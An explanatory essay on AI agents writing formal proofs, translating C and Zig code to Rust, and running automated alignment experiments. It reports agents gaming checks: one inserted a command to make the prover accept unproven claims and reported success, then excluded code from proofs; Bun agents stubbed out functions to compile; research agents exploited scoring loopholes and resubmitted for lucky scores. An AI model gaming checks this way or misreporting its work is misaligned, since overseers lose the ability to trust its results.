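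Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant. Proof assistants are programs for writing formal proofs, and each has a small core, the kernel, that checks every step. The proofs are about the compiled programs, the instructions that a processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler, which could introduce a bug into correct source code. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes the main advantage as not having to rewrite existing code in a language designed for verification.

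OpenNET reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines. OpenNET's average of 600,000 lines for each of 239 programs would come to about 143 million, which is closer to its own total than to Keles's.

The work took a few weeks. At the seL4 team's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates what Claude achieved, because seL4's proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of Claude's proofs only rule out crashes and similar failures. Machine-written proofs may also be much longer than necessary. But even if the true figure is only a hundredth of this estimate, Claude did 180 person-years of expert work in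 those weeks.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, which can let an attacker take control. Trying to prove that code is correct is a good way to find such bugs because the proof fails at the faulty line, even if the input that triggers the bug is rare.

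If a library needed changes, the proof covers the changed version. Users benefit only after the maintainers accept the fix and release it, and the maintainers already face the backlog from Project Glasswing and similar searches.

### What the 123 proofs leave out

A proof about a library's test programs doesn't cover everything the library can do. An application might call a function that no fuzz test reaches, or call functions in an order that the tests never use. Anthropic also failed to prove some of its targets, and it is publishing the specifications for those so that others can try. It is also publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, and has invited independent verification. Outsiders can check this work much more easily than Glasswing's secret findings, because anyone with the files can run Rocq on them.

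The proofs also assume a simplified computer. Each program runs as a single thread, doing one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory and all its code in one file. Real applications often run many threads at once and load shared libraries at startup. OpenNET notes that the proofs don't cover faults caused by threads, library loading or malfunctioning hardware.

Anthropic modeled RISC-V, a simple instruction set, but most servers and desktop computers use x86. A compiler produces different instructions for each, so a proof about the RISC-V version of a library doesn't carry over to the version that most people run. The bug fixes apply to both versions because they are in the source code.

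Eight days later, Leip (2026) gave a partial answer in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presenting a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux from start to finish. Leip believes it is the first such proof published. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 produced it using leading AI models guided by human experts. Leip says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V, and the two companies are still working on a method that scales to many programs.

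Proofs of compiled code also go out of date quickly. A new release changes the instructions, and a compiler upgrade can change them even when the source code stays the same, so somebody has to repair or redo the proof. When proofs took person-years, this alone would have ruled them out for software that changes every month. A project with cheap agents could have them update the proof before each release, much as it now runs its tests.

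### Writing new software together with its proof

Developers can also have agents write a program and its proof together. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes doing this at the German security company secunet. The agents worked in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada that makes programs easier to analyze. The tool GNATprove turns SPARK code into proof obligations and proves most of them automatically.

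The agent starts from a description or a published standard. It writes tests, a specification and the code, then runs GNATprove. When an obligation fails, the tool returns an error message, often with example values that break the rule, and the agent uses this to make repairs. After each project, the agent adds what it learned to a file of instructions for the next one. A human supervisor sets the direction and reviews the results but never writes code, specifications or proofs.

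The resulting collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, all of which GNATprove accepted. It includes encryption methods, software for secure web connections and private networks, and a messaging program that runs without an ordinary operating system. A person wrote one component, a hash map (a kind of lookup table), which accounts for 1,800 of the lines and 5,039 of the obligations.

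Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model fees. One of them was FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version, while the agent needed about six hours of supervision. The ratio of developer hours to supervision hours is 40, or about 20 when Philipp includes the time spent on review and on building the instruction file.

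Philipp calls this single comparison "illustrative only." A more experienced developer might have been much faster. The ratio also measures human hours, not calendar time, and a full run of the prover alone takes hours.

The agents used commercial models, first GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp switched mainly to save money and saw no change in quality, which suggests that the prover's feedback matters more than the choice of model. Some models are also built for this kind of work, such as Mistral's Leanstral, an open-weight model for writing code with formal proofs. Small security companies and volunteer projects can get access to such models, so Philipp's result is more encouraging for them than one from a restricted model would be.

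### Defects that passed every proof

Most of Philipp's collection has a fairly weak guarantee, which is that the code never overflows, reads outside an array or uses memory before setting it. Only some components, including the standard hash functions and AES encryption, have proofs that they compute the right answer. None of the communication protocols has a proof that it works or is secure as a whole.

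Two bugs got through because of this. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The code never read out of bounds, so every proof succeeded. Philipp caught the error with published test values for the larger sizes.

The other bug was in the agent's implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. Both sides of an SSH connection compute secret keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of the values. Again every proof succeeded, and so did the opening exchange of messages, which doesn't depend on that order. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If Philipp had tested the agent's program only against a copy of itself, both ends would have made the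 same mistake and the connection would have worked.

Some important properties are hard to express as proofs of this kind. For example, a program can compute the right answer and still leak a secret key through small differences in its running time, so Philipp had to build separate timing tests and make the agent pass those too.

The agent also cheated. When it could not prove some obligations for an encryption module, it inserted a command that makes the prover accept a statement without proof, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned this use of the command. The agent later began excluding whole stretches of code from the proof instead. An automatic ban on exclusions would not work, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. So a person still has to check what the agent left unproven.

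### Does the hard part move to the specification?

Many specialists argue that AI makes proofs easier to produce but that people still have the harder job of deciding what to prove. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to translate one of the company's software packages into formal logic. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes, some for errors that depend on the timing of parallel tasks. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real but say that a run like this doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model's own description of the program and the properties the model chose.

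Lean Squad is an automated workflow that researches a codebase, writes specifications and proves theorems with almost no human work. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) applied it to three real codebases, where it produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems is weak evidence that the workflow is useful, since an agent that picks its own theorems can pick easy or trivial ones. The autopilot bugs are better evidence, because a person can confirm them without trusting the specification.

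People who have tried to write reliable specifications report that doing so took most of their effort. Succinct, a cryptography company, used Claude to formalize a research paper. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the definitions and theorem statements were harder to write than the proofs. People had to compare them with the paper by hand, and Claude's versions were cluttered, so staff spent most of their time revising them until a human auditor could read them.

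Customers can struggle to tell what a proof covers, as shown by a dispute over libcrux, a cryptography library with formal proofs for part of its code. In February 2026 Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. Cryspen, which makes libcrux, replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified part. Symbolic Software then reported three bugs there, two of them in the mathematical part of ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* defends proofs as a way to eliminate whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Cryspen also promised to document the limits more clearly. Keles, who is optimistic about verification, likewise warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified."

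The objection holds for software with unusual or disputed requirements. If people spend half of such a project on the specification, even instant proofs would only double its speed.

Many useful specifications take little work to write. "Never read outside an array" means the same thing in every program, and Anthropic and Theorem could turn OSS-Fuzz's existing test programs into specifications for 123 libraries. Those specifications cover little of what a library should do, but they rule out errors that attackers often exploit.

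Software can also be proved correct against a published standard. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, matches the format's official description. *Who watches the watchers* describes a separate project in which ten agents built their own version of zlib and proved it correct.

Where there is no exact standard, developers can test the specification itself. In another part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote a program that runs a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. To check the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both Claude's program and the usual Python interpreter. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were in known edge cases. This is ordinary testing, which can miss errors, but people have to examine only the hundreds of cases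 where the results differ.

### Who checks the checker?

Kleppmann considered it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, because the checker is a small program that developers have verified. In August 2026 the developers of Lean published two reports on soundness bugs in its kernel, which checks proofs. A soundness bug can make a checker accept a proof of something false, and in standard logic any statement follows from such a falsehood.

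AI makes such bugs more dangerous. A mathematician who wants a correct proof is unlikely to find a flaw in the kernel by accident, but an agent rewarded for satisfying the checker might look for one, much as Philipp's agent looked for ways around the prover. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) acknowledges that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including the kernel.

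The same agents have helped to build the remedy. Lean's October release includes four additional kernels, and users can have all of them recheck a proof. One, called con-leche, has a proof of its own consistency, which Claude wrote under heavy supervision from the developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so its checking method can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The extra safety didn't make con-leche slower, since it needs only 69% as many instructions as the official kernel to check Lean's main mathematical library.

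This assurance is partly circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and researchers had just found bugs in that kernel. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and its supporting software, which could contain errors. To reduce this second risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then proved that the translation follows the same checking method. An error in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to appear in Rust's compiler too, so a false proof is unlikely to pass both versions.

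De Moura says the current way of running outside kernels still doesn't scale to the biggest Lean projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines. Anthropic's 180 million lines are in Rocq, so Lean's bugs don't affect them, but they depend on Rocq's kernel just as Lean proofs depend on Lean's.

Errors in the proof checker look easier to catch than errors in the specification. Thousands of projects share one kernel, several teams can write independent versions of it, and any disagreement between the versions automatically reveals an error. Each program has its own specification, which someone who understands the program's purpose has to read.

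### What to prove first, and who would use it

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists web browsers and operating systems among the programs most worth verifying. A flaw in a browser can let a malicious website gain access to the user's machine, and a flaw in an operating system can give an attacker control of everything on it. Browsers and operating systems are also some of the largest programs in use.

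The article therefore suggests that funders make two kinds of bets. The riskier one is to develop methods for verifying codebases of roughly a million lines. The safer one is to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines with tools that exist or will soon, and to plan for adoption from the start. Anthropic's project is closer to the safer bet. A program of 18,000 instructions is far smaller than a browser, and a proof that covers small libraries one at a time doesn't cover how they work together.

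Old programming languages add another obstacle. Proving something about source code requires a precise mathematical description of the language, and some languages that businesses still depend on, such as COBOL, may lack one. Working on compiled code avoids the need to describe each language, since one description of a processor serves every language that compiles to it. But the IBM mainframes that run much of the world's COBOL would need their own description.

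Verified code may protect nobody if developers don't use it. In 2016 Microsoft Research, the French institute Inria and Carnegie Mellon University began Project Everest to produce verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections, which developers could adopt without other changes. Almost a decade later, Ahman et al. report both successes and failures. Verified cryptography is easier to adopt because a function that follows a published standard can replace another without the user noticing. Python has already adopted cryptographic functions with machine-checked proofs, according to OpenNET.

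A maintainer has more to consider when the verified version replaces a large, familiar program. The new version needs the same features and speed, and contributors may have to learn a new language to change it and then repair the proof. Agents can do much of the repair, but the maintainer has to be willing to take responsibility for the code. Philipp found that his agents' code could be reviewed but wasn't always clean. In FrodoKEM, for example, the agent copied the same logic for each size instead of writing it once.

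Proofs of existing compiled code avoid most of these difficulties, because users keep the program they already have. Small projects could also afford them, if Philipp's €150 for three modules is typical. Such projects are more likely to lack the right supervisor than the money, since the work takes 16 hours of supervision by someone who knows enough to spot a wrong specification.

For programs too large to prove correct soon, the article on cyber resilience recommends measures that cover more code and produce results faster. One candidate is rewriting old code in a language that prevents most memory errors, because the compiler then enforces a basic specification that nobody has to write.

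## Rewriting old code in memory-safe languages

Most operating systems, browsers and network devices contain a lot of code in C or C++, languages that leave memory safety to the programmer. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, shows the danger with a password check much like this one:

```
char typed[8];
int allowed = 0;
strcpy(typed, input);
if (strcmp(typed, "s3cr8tpw") == 0)
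    allowed = 1;
if (allowed)
    printf("Welcome!");
```

The variable `typed` has room for eight characters, but `strcpy` copies everything the visitor enters. A longer entry overwrites whatever is stored next in memory. If that is the variable `allowed`, the extra characters replace its zero. The program treats any nonzero value as a yes, so a long enough wrong password gets the visitor in.

### How Rust prevents memory errors

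Rust, a language about as fast as C, tracks the length of each array and stops the program if it tries to read or write past the end. It also prevents use after free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released for other uses.

For this, Rust has rules of ownership. Every value has exactly one owner, and Rust frees the value's memory when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program can borrow the value, but no loan may outlast it, and while one part is changing the value no other part may hold a loan. The compiler checks these rules before the program runs, and it rejects this example:

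```
let message = String::from("hello");
let view = &message;     // borrow the message
drop(message);           // free its memory
println!("{view}");      // error: the loan outlasts the message
```

Rust's compiler can't check some necessary operations, such as calls to a C library. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe" and are responsible for getting them right. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a near miss involving such a call in Bun, a program for running JavaScript applications. An AI agent wrote code that handed a data pipe to a C library to close. The library needed a moment to finish closing the pipe, but Rust would have freed the pipe's memory immediately because no Rust code still needed it. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. The code compiled, but a second agent caught the error in review.

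Programs written in safe Rust can still crash or do the wrong thing. A failed check may prevent a break-in but take down a service, and Wallach attributes a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 to such a failure.

### Where the 70 percent estimate comes from

Advocates of rewriting often say that memory errors cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Wallach takes the number from data Microsoft presented in 2023 and applies it to reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and Chrome. ITPro's *DARPA wants to accelerate translation of C code to Rust* cites a similar Consumer Reports estimate of up to 70% for browsers and operating-system kernels.

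The evidence comes mainly from a few huge programs that many people study and attack. The share of flaws caused by memory errors could be very different in a small library. The estimate also counts reported flaws rather than successful attacks, and many attackers get in by tricking people into giving them access.

### The Great Refactor

In August 2025 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published *The Great Refactor*, which proposes using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of important open-source code in Rust before 2030. It asks for $100 million and recommends a focused research organization, a nonprofit with one technical goal and a limited life. The organization would start with widely used libraries that have few maintainers, especially those that read file formats or handle network traffic.

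IFP's best evidence that changing languages works is Android, where memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of vulnerabilities in six years. Wallach describes this as several years of gradually rewriting sensitive code, and notes that some memory errors remain.

The proposal works out at $1 a line. Wallach quotes an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines, or $1,000 a line, so IFP is counting on a thousandfold saving. Bradley and Sastry, who wrote the proposal, budget most of the money for people, with about $70 million for a staff of 43 and only $5 million for AI services. Fifteen of the staff would be Rust engineers who validate the translations. Each would have to check more than 5,000 lines every working day for five years. That is far too fast for a proper review, so the plan can only work if automatic checks do nearly all of the validation.

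IFP expects the project to save about $2 billion. It assumes that a vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit one in 200, and that each exploited one costs $4.8 million. The average cost is then $27,000 per vulnerability, so saving $2 billion would mean eliminating about 74,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, or one in every 1,350 lines. The code may have fewer than that, but the project would break even with about 3,700. Bradley and Sastry estimate that Heartbleed, a single memory error in the encryption library OpenSSL, cost $500 million or more.

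Nobody appears to have funded the project. In July 2026 IFP still said on its page that the ideas in its series "need people to build them," and daily.dev's summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article lists the $100 million among the remaining obstacles.

Other organizations have taken on smaller pieces of the same work. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the Rust version was as fast as the original, but the AI's translations needed continuing human oversight. Rudra's *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, is paying for a three-year PhD project on translating hundreds of thousands of lines of C.

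### TRACTOR and Intel's IDEAS

The US government is paying for research on the translation tools. In June 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) with six teams. Wallach manages the program. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, the translations should match the quality and style of code written by a skilled Rust developer. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one team, from four universities, received $5 million.

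Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a correct translation. Wallach gives the example of a tiny C program that greets the user by name and may crash if the user gives no name. An older tool, c2rust, turns it into dozens of lines of unsafe Rust that crash in the same way. A person would write three or four safe lines that print an empty name. If the old code is the only specification, somebody has to decide whether the translation should preserve the crash.

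Intel's entry, IDEAS, gives the AI model much less freedom than a typical coding agent has. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe how it works:

1. Ordinary software maps which parts of the C program depend on which, and picks the next function or data structure to translate.
2. The model gets that piece, the relevant Rust so far, and examples of how the rest of the C program uses it. It writes a Rust version. A setting forbids unsafe code, so the compiler rejects any attempt that contains it and the model tries again.
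3. The model writes a thin wrapper, which may be unsafe, so that the remaining C code can call the new Rust.
4. IDEAS tests the mixed program. If a test fails, it translates the piece again from scratch.

After the last piece, IDEAS removes the wrappers.

TRACTOR's evaluators supplied 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each, chosen for their tricky uses of memory. When given test results as feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced translations that passed every test for 75 projects, and GPT-5.4 did so for 70. Without that feedback, the totals were 73 and 63. Both models are commercial, and Intel has made IDEAS open source.

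Arvinte and Cornelius then tried a much larger program, a command-line example for the Git library libgit2, and deliberately left out its tests. IDEAS turned 112,000 lines of C into Rust that compiled with no unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately. Some functions were empty placeholders, and one comparison checked whether two values were stored at the same address instead of whether they were equal. Fixing these problems took eight hours of human work and about $6.50 in AI fees. The official benchmark script then ran without crashing, and the git blame command gave exactly the right output on Git's own code, but the other commands could still contain errors.

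Many C projects have poor tests, so Intel also had Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, write tests for 68 libraries. The tests covered 88% of the code's branches on average and cost about $13 per project. Translations guided by these tests did as well as those guided by expert-written tests.

### Moving Bun to Rust

Bun's old code was written in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which has since been released commercially.

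Sumner first talked with Claude for about three hours to produce a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, tested the method on three files, and translated all 1,448, with up to 64 agents working at once. For each file, one agent wrote the code and two others looked for mistakes. The agents later had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors. When they were told to make everything compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones, until Sumner made the reviewers' instructions stricter.

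The agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Such estimates tend to be optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says a nine-month rewrite can end up taking more than two years.

The new version passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes nearly 1.4 million separate checks on Linux, before Sumner merged it on May 14. He says he didn't skip or delete any tests. According to heise's *AI Porting*, critics objected to changes in some old tests that let the Rust version pass.

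The stable release, Bun 1.4, came out 109 days after the work began, on August 20. The translation took only about a tenth of that time. The team also added many other features in those months, so the port doesn't account for the whole delay.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of release builds. In another, an agent had left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects hit the new limit and triggered an old mistake in the Zig code that the agents had copied. Rust stopped the program, whereas the old Mac and Linux release builds would have written past the end of an array.

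The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig release. Prisma, a database company, ran the same script on both versions and found that a memory leak was gone.

The Rust code still had some memory errors, since about 4% of it is in unsafe blocks. A digest of the project's changes, *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), lists 36 reachable security issues that the developers patched in the week of the merge. Another, *GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails* (2026), describes use-after-free fixes made in June. It isn't clear how many of these flaws came from the translation and how many were already in the Zig code.

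### Size, tests and cost

| Program | Lines of old code | AI fees per line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 TRACTOR projects | 150–3,000 each | not published | 75 passed every test |
| libgit2 example | 112,000 | $0.02 | crashed until repaired |
| Bun | 535,496 | $0.31 | passed every test, 19 known new faults |

Bun was the largest program, but its translation initially worked better than libgit2's. The Bun translation used a stronger model, an expert who watched the agents for most of the 11 days, and a huge test suite that didn't depend on the programming language. The libgit2 translation had no tests to guide it. Good tests seem to matter more than size, although three cases with different models can't settle the question.

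At Bun's rate, AI fees for 100 million lines would be $31 million instead of the $5 million that Bradley and Sastry budget. The whole project would still cost only about $1.25 a line.

The thousandfold saving over human work is harder to believe. At the salaries and overheads in IFP's budget, Sumner's three engineers would have cost about $840,000 for the year, or $1.60 a line. By that measure, AI made the Bun rewrite about five times cheaper. The estimate of $1,000 a line may be right for code that nobody understands any more or that needs expensive certification. Bun benefited more from the time saved. Sumner says his team would never have given up a year of other work for a rewrite, and the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one by one.

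### Objections to rewriting working code

Old code contains years of small fixes for problems that nobody wrote down. In a 2000 essay, Joel Spolsky warned that programmers throw this knowledge away when they start again from scratch. A literal translation keeps most of it by carrying the odd-looking fixes into the new language. Sumner chose this approach for Bun and left the tidying for later, accepting that some old mistakes would survive too. IFP suggests improving the design during translation where appropriate, which risks losing some of the fixes. For a library with few tests, it looks much safer to translate first and redesign afterwards.

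Translation can also replace memory errors with logic errors. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports 44 security advisories, none for memory bugs, for Ubuntu's Rust tools, which include basic commands such as cp and rm. A library whose C version has had few problems for years could become less secure for a while after translation.

IFP responds that AI models are better at judging code than at writing it, so they can check that a translation matches the original, with experts reviewing the important stages. This is most convincing when a tool can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, as Google did with giflib. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* aims for stronger evidence, with a tool to prove that the two versions behave alike. But IFP wants to help neglected libraries that also have enough tests to validate the translation. Few libraries are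 likely to be both neglected and well tested, which makes Intel's low-cost method of writing tests especially useful.

Even a correct translation needs someone to maintain it. Maintainers who already have a backlog of bug reports may not want 100,000 lines of unfamiliar code, particularly if they don't know Rust. IFP would contact them early, give them AI tools and documentation, and spend $10 million on grants. So far the clearest successes have had an insider in charge. Sumner could approve his own project's rewrite. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) describes how Andreas Kling chose what to port at the Ladybird browser project and started with a fairly self-contained component that had extensive tests. An outside organization would have to win the trust of each library's maintainers.

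Users may also stay on the old version. The video downloader yt-dlp now lists Bun as deprecated and supports nothing newer than 1.3.14, the last release written in Zig. IFP accepts that slow updating would remain a bottleneck, and suggests incentives for prompt updates and government purchasing rules that favor memory-safe software. Distributors can sometimes switch all their users at once, as Ubuntu is doing with its basic commands from version 26.10.

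Rewritten code is much harder to get onto home routers. Many contain dnsmasq, a small networking program that had one main maintainer when researchers disclosed serious memory errors in it in 2017. A Rust version would protect a router only after the manufacturer released an update and the router installed it.

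## Alignment experiments with a measurable score

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, even in untested situations. People who translate old code can check the new program by comparing its results with those of the old one. Alignment researchers seldom have such a reference, because no existing AI system behaves well enough to serve as one.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that alignment research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Working on well-specified problems takes researchers' time away from vaguer, riskier ideas that need more human judgment, so they propose giving the well-specified problems to AI agents. In 2026, Anthropic published two experiments that tried this. In both, the agents ran mainly on commercial Claude models and did most of their work on small open-weight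 models.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The first experiment studied weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI models that are more capable than they are, and whose answers they can't mark reliably. Researchers can study this problem now by using a small, weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Ideally, the stronger model learns the intended task without copying the weak model's errors.

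The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. Their main task was to compare two chatbot answers and predict which one people would prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered," or PGR, which SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research* gives as

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

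The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% after training on the teacher's labels has recovered 5 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

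The experiment went as follows:

1. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each received a separate workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting point. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) mentions reweighting the training data as one of them.
2. Each agent thought of a method, wrote the code and trained the student, which took less than two hours per run.
3. It sent the student's predictions to a server that held the correct answers, and the server returned a PGR.
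4. It shared its findings and code with the other agents and decided what to try next.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time. This cost about $18,000 in AI fees and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents had about seven times as many hours. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, and the best of many scores is partly luck. But luck can't explain most of the gap, because the agents' best method also worked on tasks they hadn't developed it for. It scored 0.94 on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on math and made the student worse on code.

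Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the student's own first guess. It corrects the labels, trains the student, and repeats. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. The methods that scored above 0.9 may therefore never have been tested in production. Wen and colleagues suspect their set-up limited the gain, since they tried only one simple way of getting the student's first guesses. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data at hand.

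Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and ended at a little under three times the human score. Trammell expects this duplication from many copies of one model, but here a few vague sentences from a person did a lot to prevent it. Making the agents follow a detailed workflow hurt their work, because they stopped running small tests before committing to large ones.

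Agents sometimes raised the score without solving the problem, by exploiting patterns in the data or weaknesses in the scoring. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

### Ten kinds of bad behavior

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader job. They chose ten common alignment failures with existing public benchmarks and, for each, a small open-weight model that exhibited it. Four agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent picked a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used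 benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and a separate program scored it.

The score for each benchmark resembles PGR. It measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result training closes, so a model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75%. The overall score is the geometric mean of three to five such shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. An agent that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore gets zero, although the ordinary average would be 60%.

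This rule matters because a method can easily score well on a single benchmark without fixing the broader failure. When the researchers scored one team on only one prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Larger model in the transfer test |
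|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times the size |
| Concealing uncertainty | sounds sure of things it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Hallucination | makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert steps for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% | 3.7 times |
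| Social bias | lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | obeys a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Prompt injection | follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2 times |
| Deception | contradicts its own answer when under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Reward hacking | pursues a measure of the goal instead of the goal | 96% | 2 times |

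For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. All ten methods also transferred to larger models. For example, the method against deception, which the agents developed on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, worked on one 4.5 times larger. That is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial, though the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters.

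Anthropic also paid 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience, to spend up to eight hours on each idea for fixing a failure. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, whereas the agents typically had more than 150 attempts per failure and could keep the best.

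On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Both used the same basic approach of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives when asked plainly. The agents' advantage may have come mostly from repeated trials, which are cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in AI fees, not counting the GPU, compared with $150 for a researcher.

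Chen and colleagues also compared 30 teams of agents that started from a human idea with 30 teams that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Pushing agents in different directions had helped a lot in the earlier experiment, but these agents were newer and had a literature survey to draw on. They relied heavily on published work, and 98% of their proposals for sycophancy were versions of one known technique.

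### Side effects and untested cases

The experiment had only a coarse check against methods that make a model safer by making it less useful. With so few test questions, the check could reliably reject only drops in score of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A version of the paper with a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), says that the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

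A model can also appear safer by refusing more requests. In a separate week-long run, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Another version scored 48 but exceeded the researchers' limit on refusals of harmless requests. If the researchers had not measured these refusals, the agents would have delivered a model that scored more than twice as high but was much less helpful.

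A model reviewed the agents' work after the runs and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The reviewing model relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it may miss more cheating if future agents conceal it better in that reasoning.

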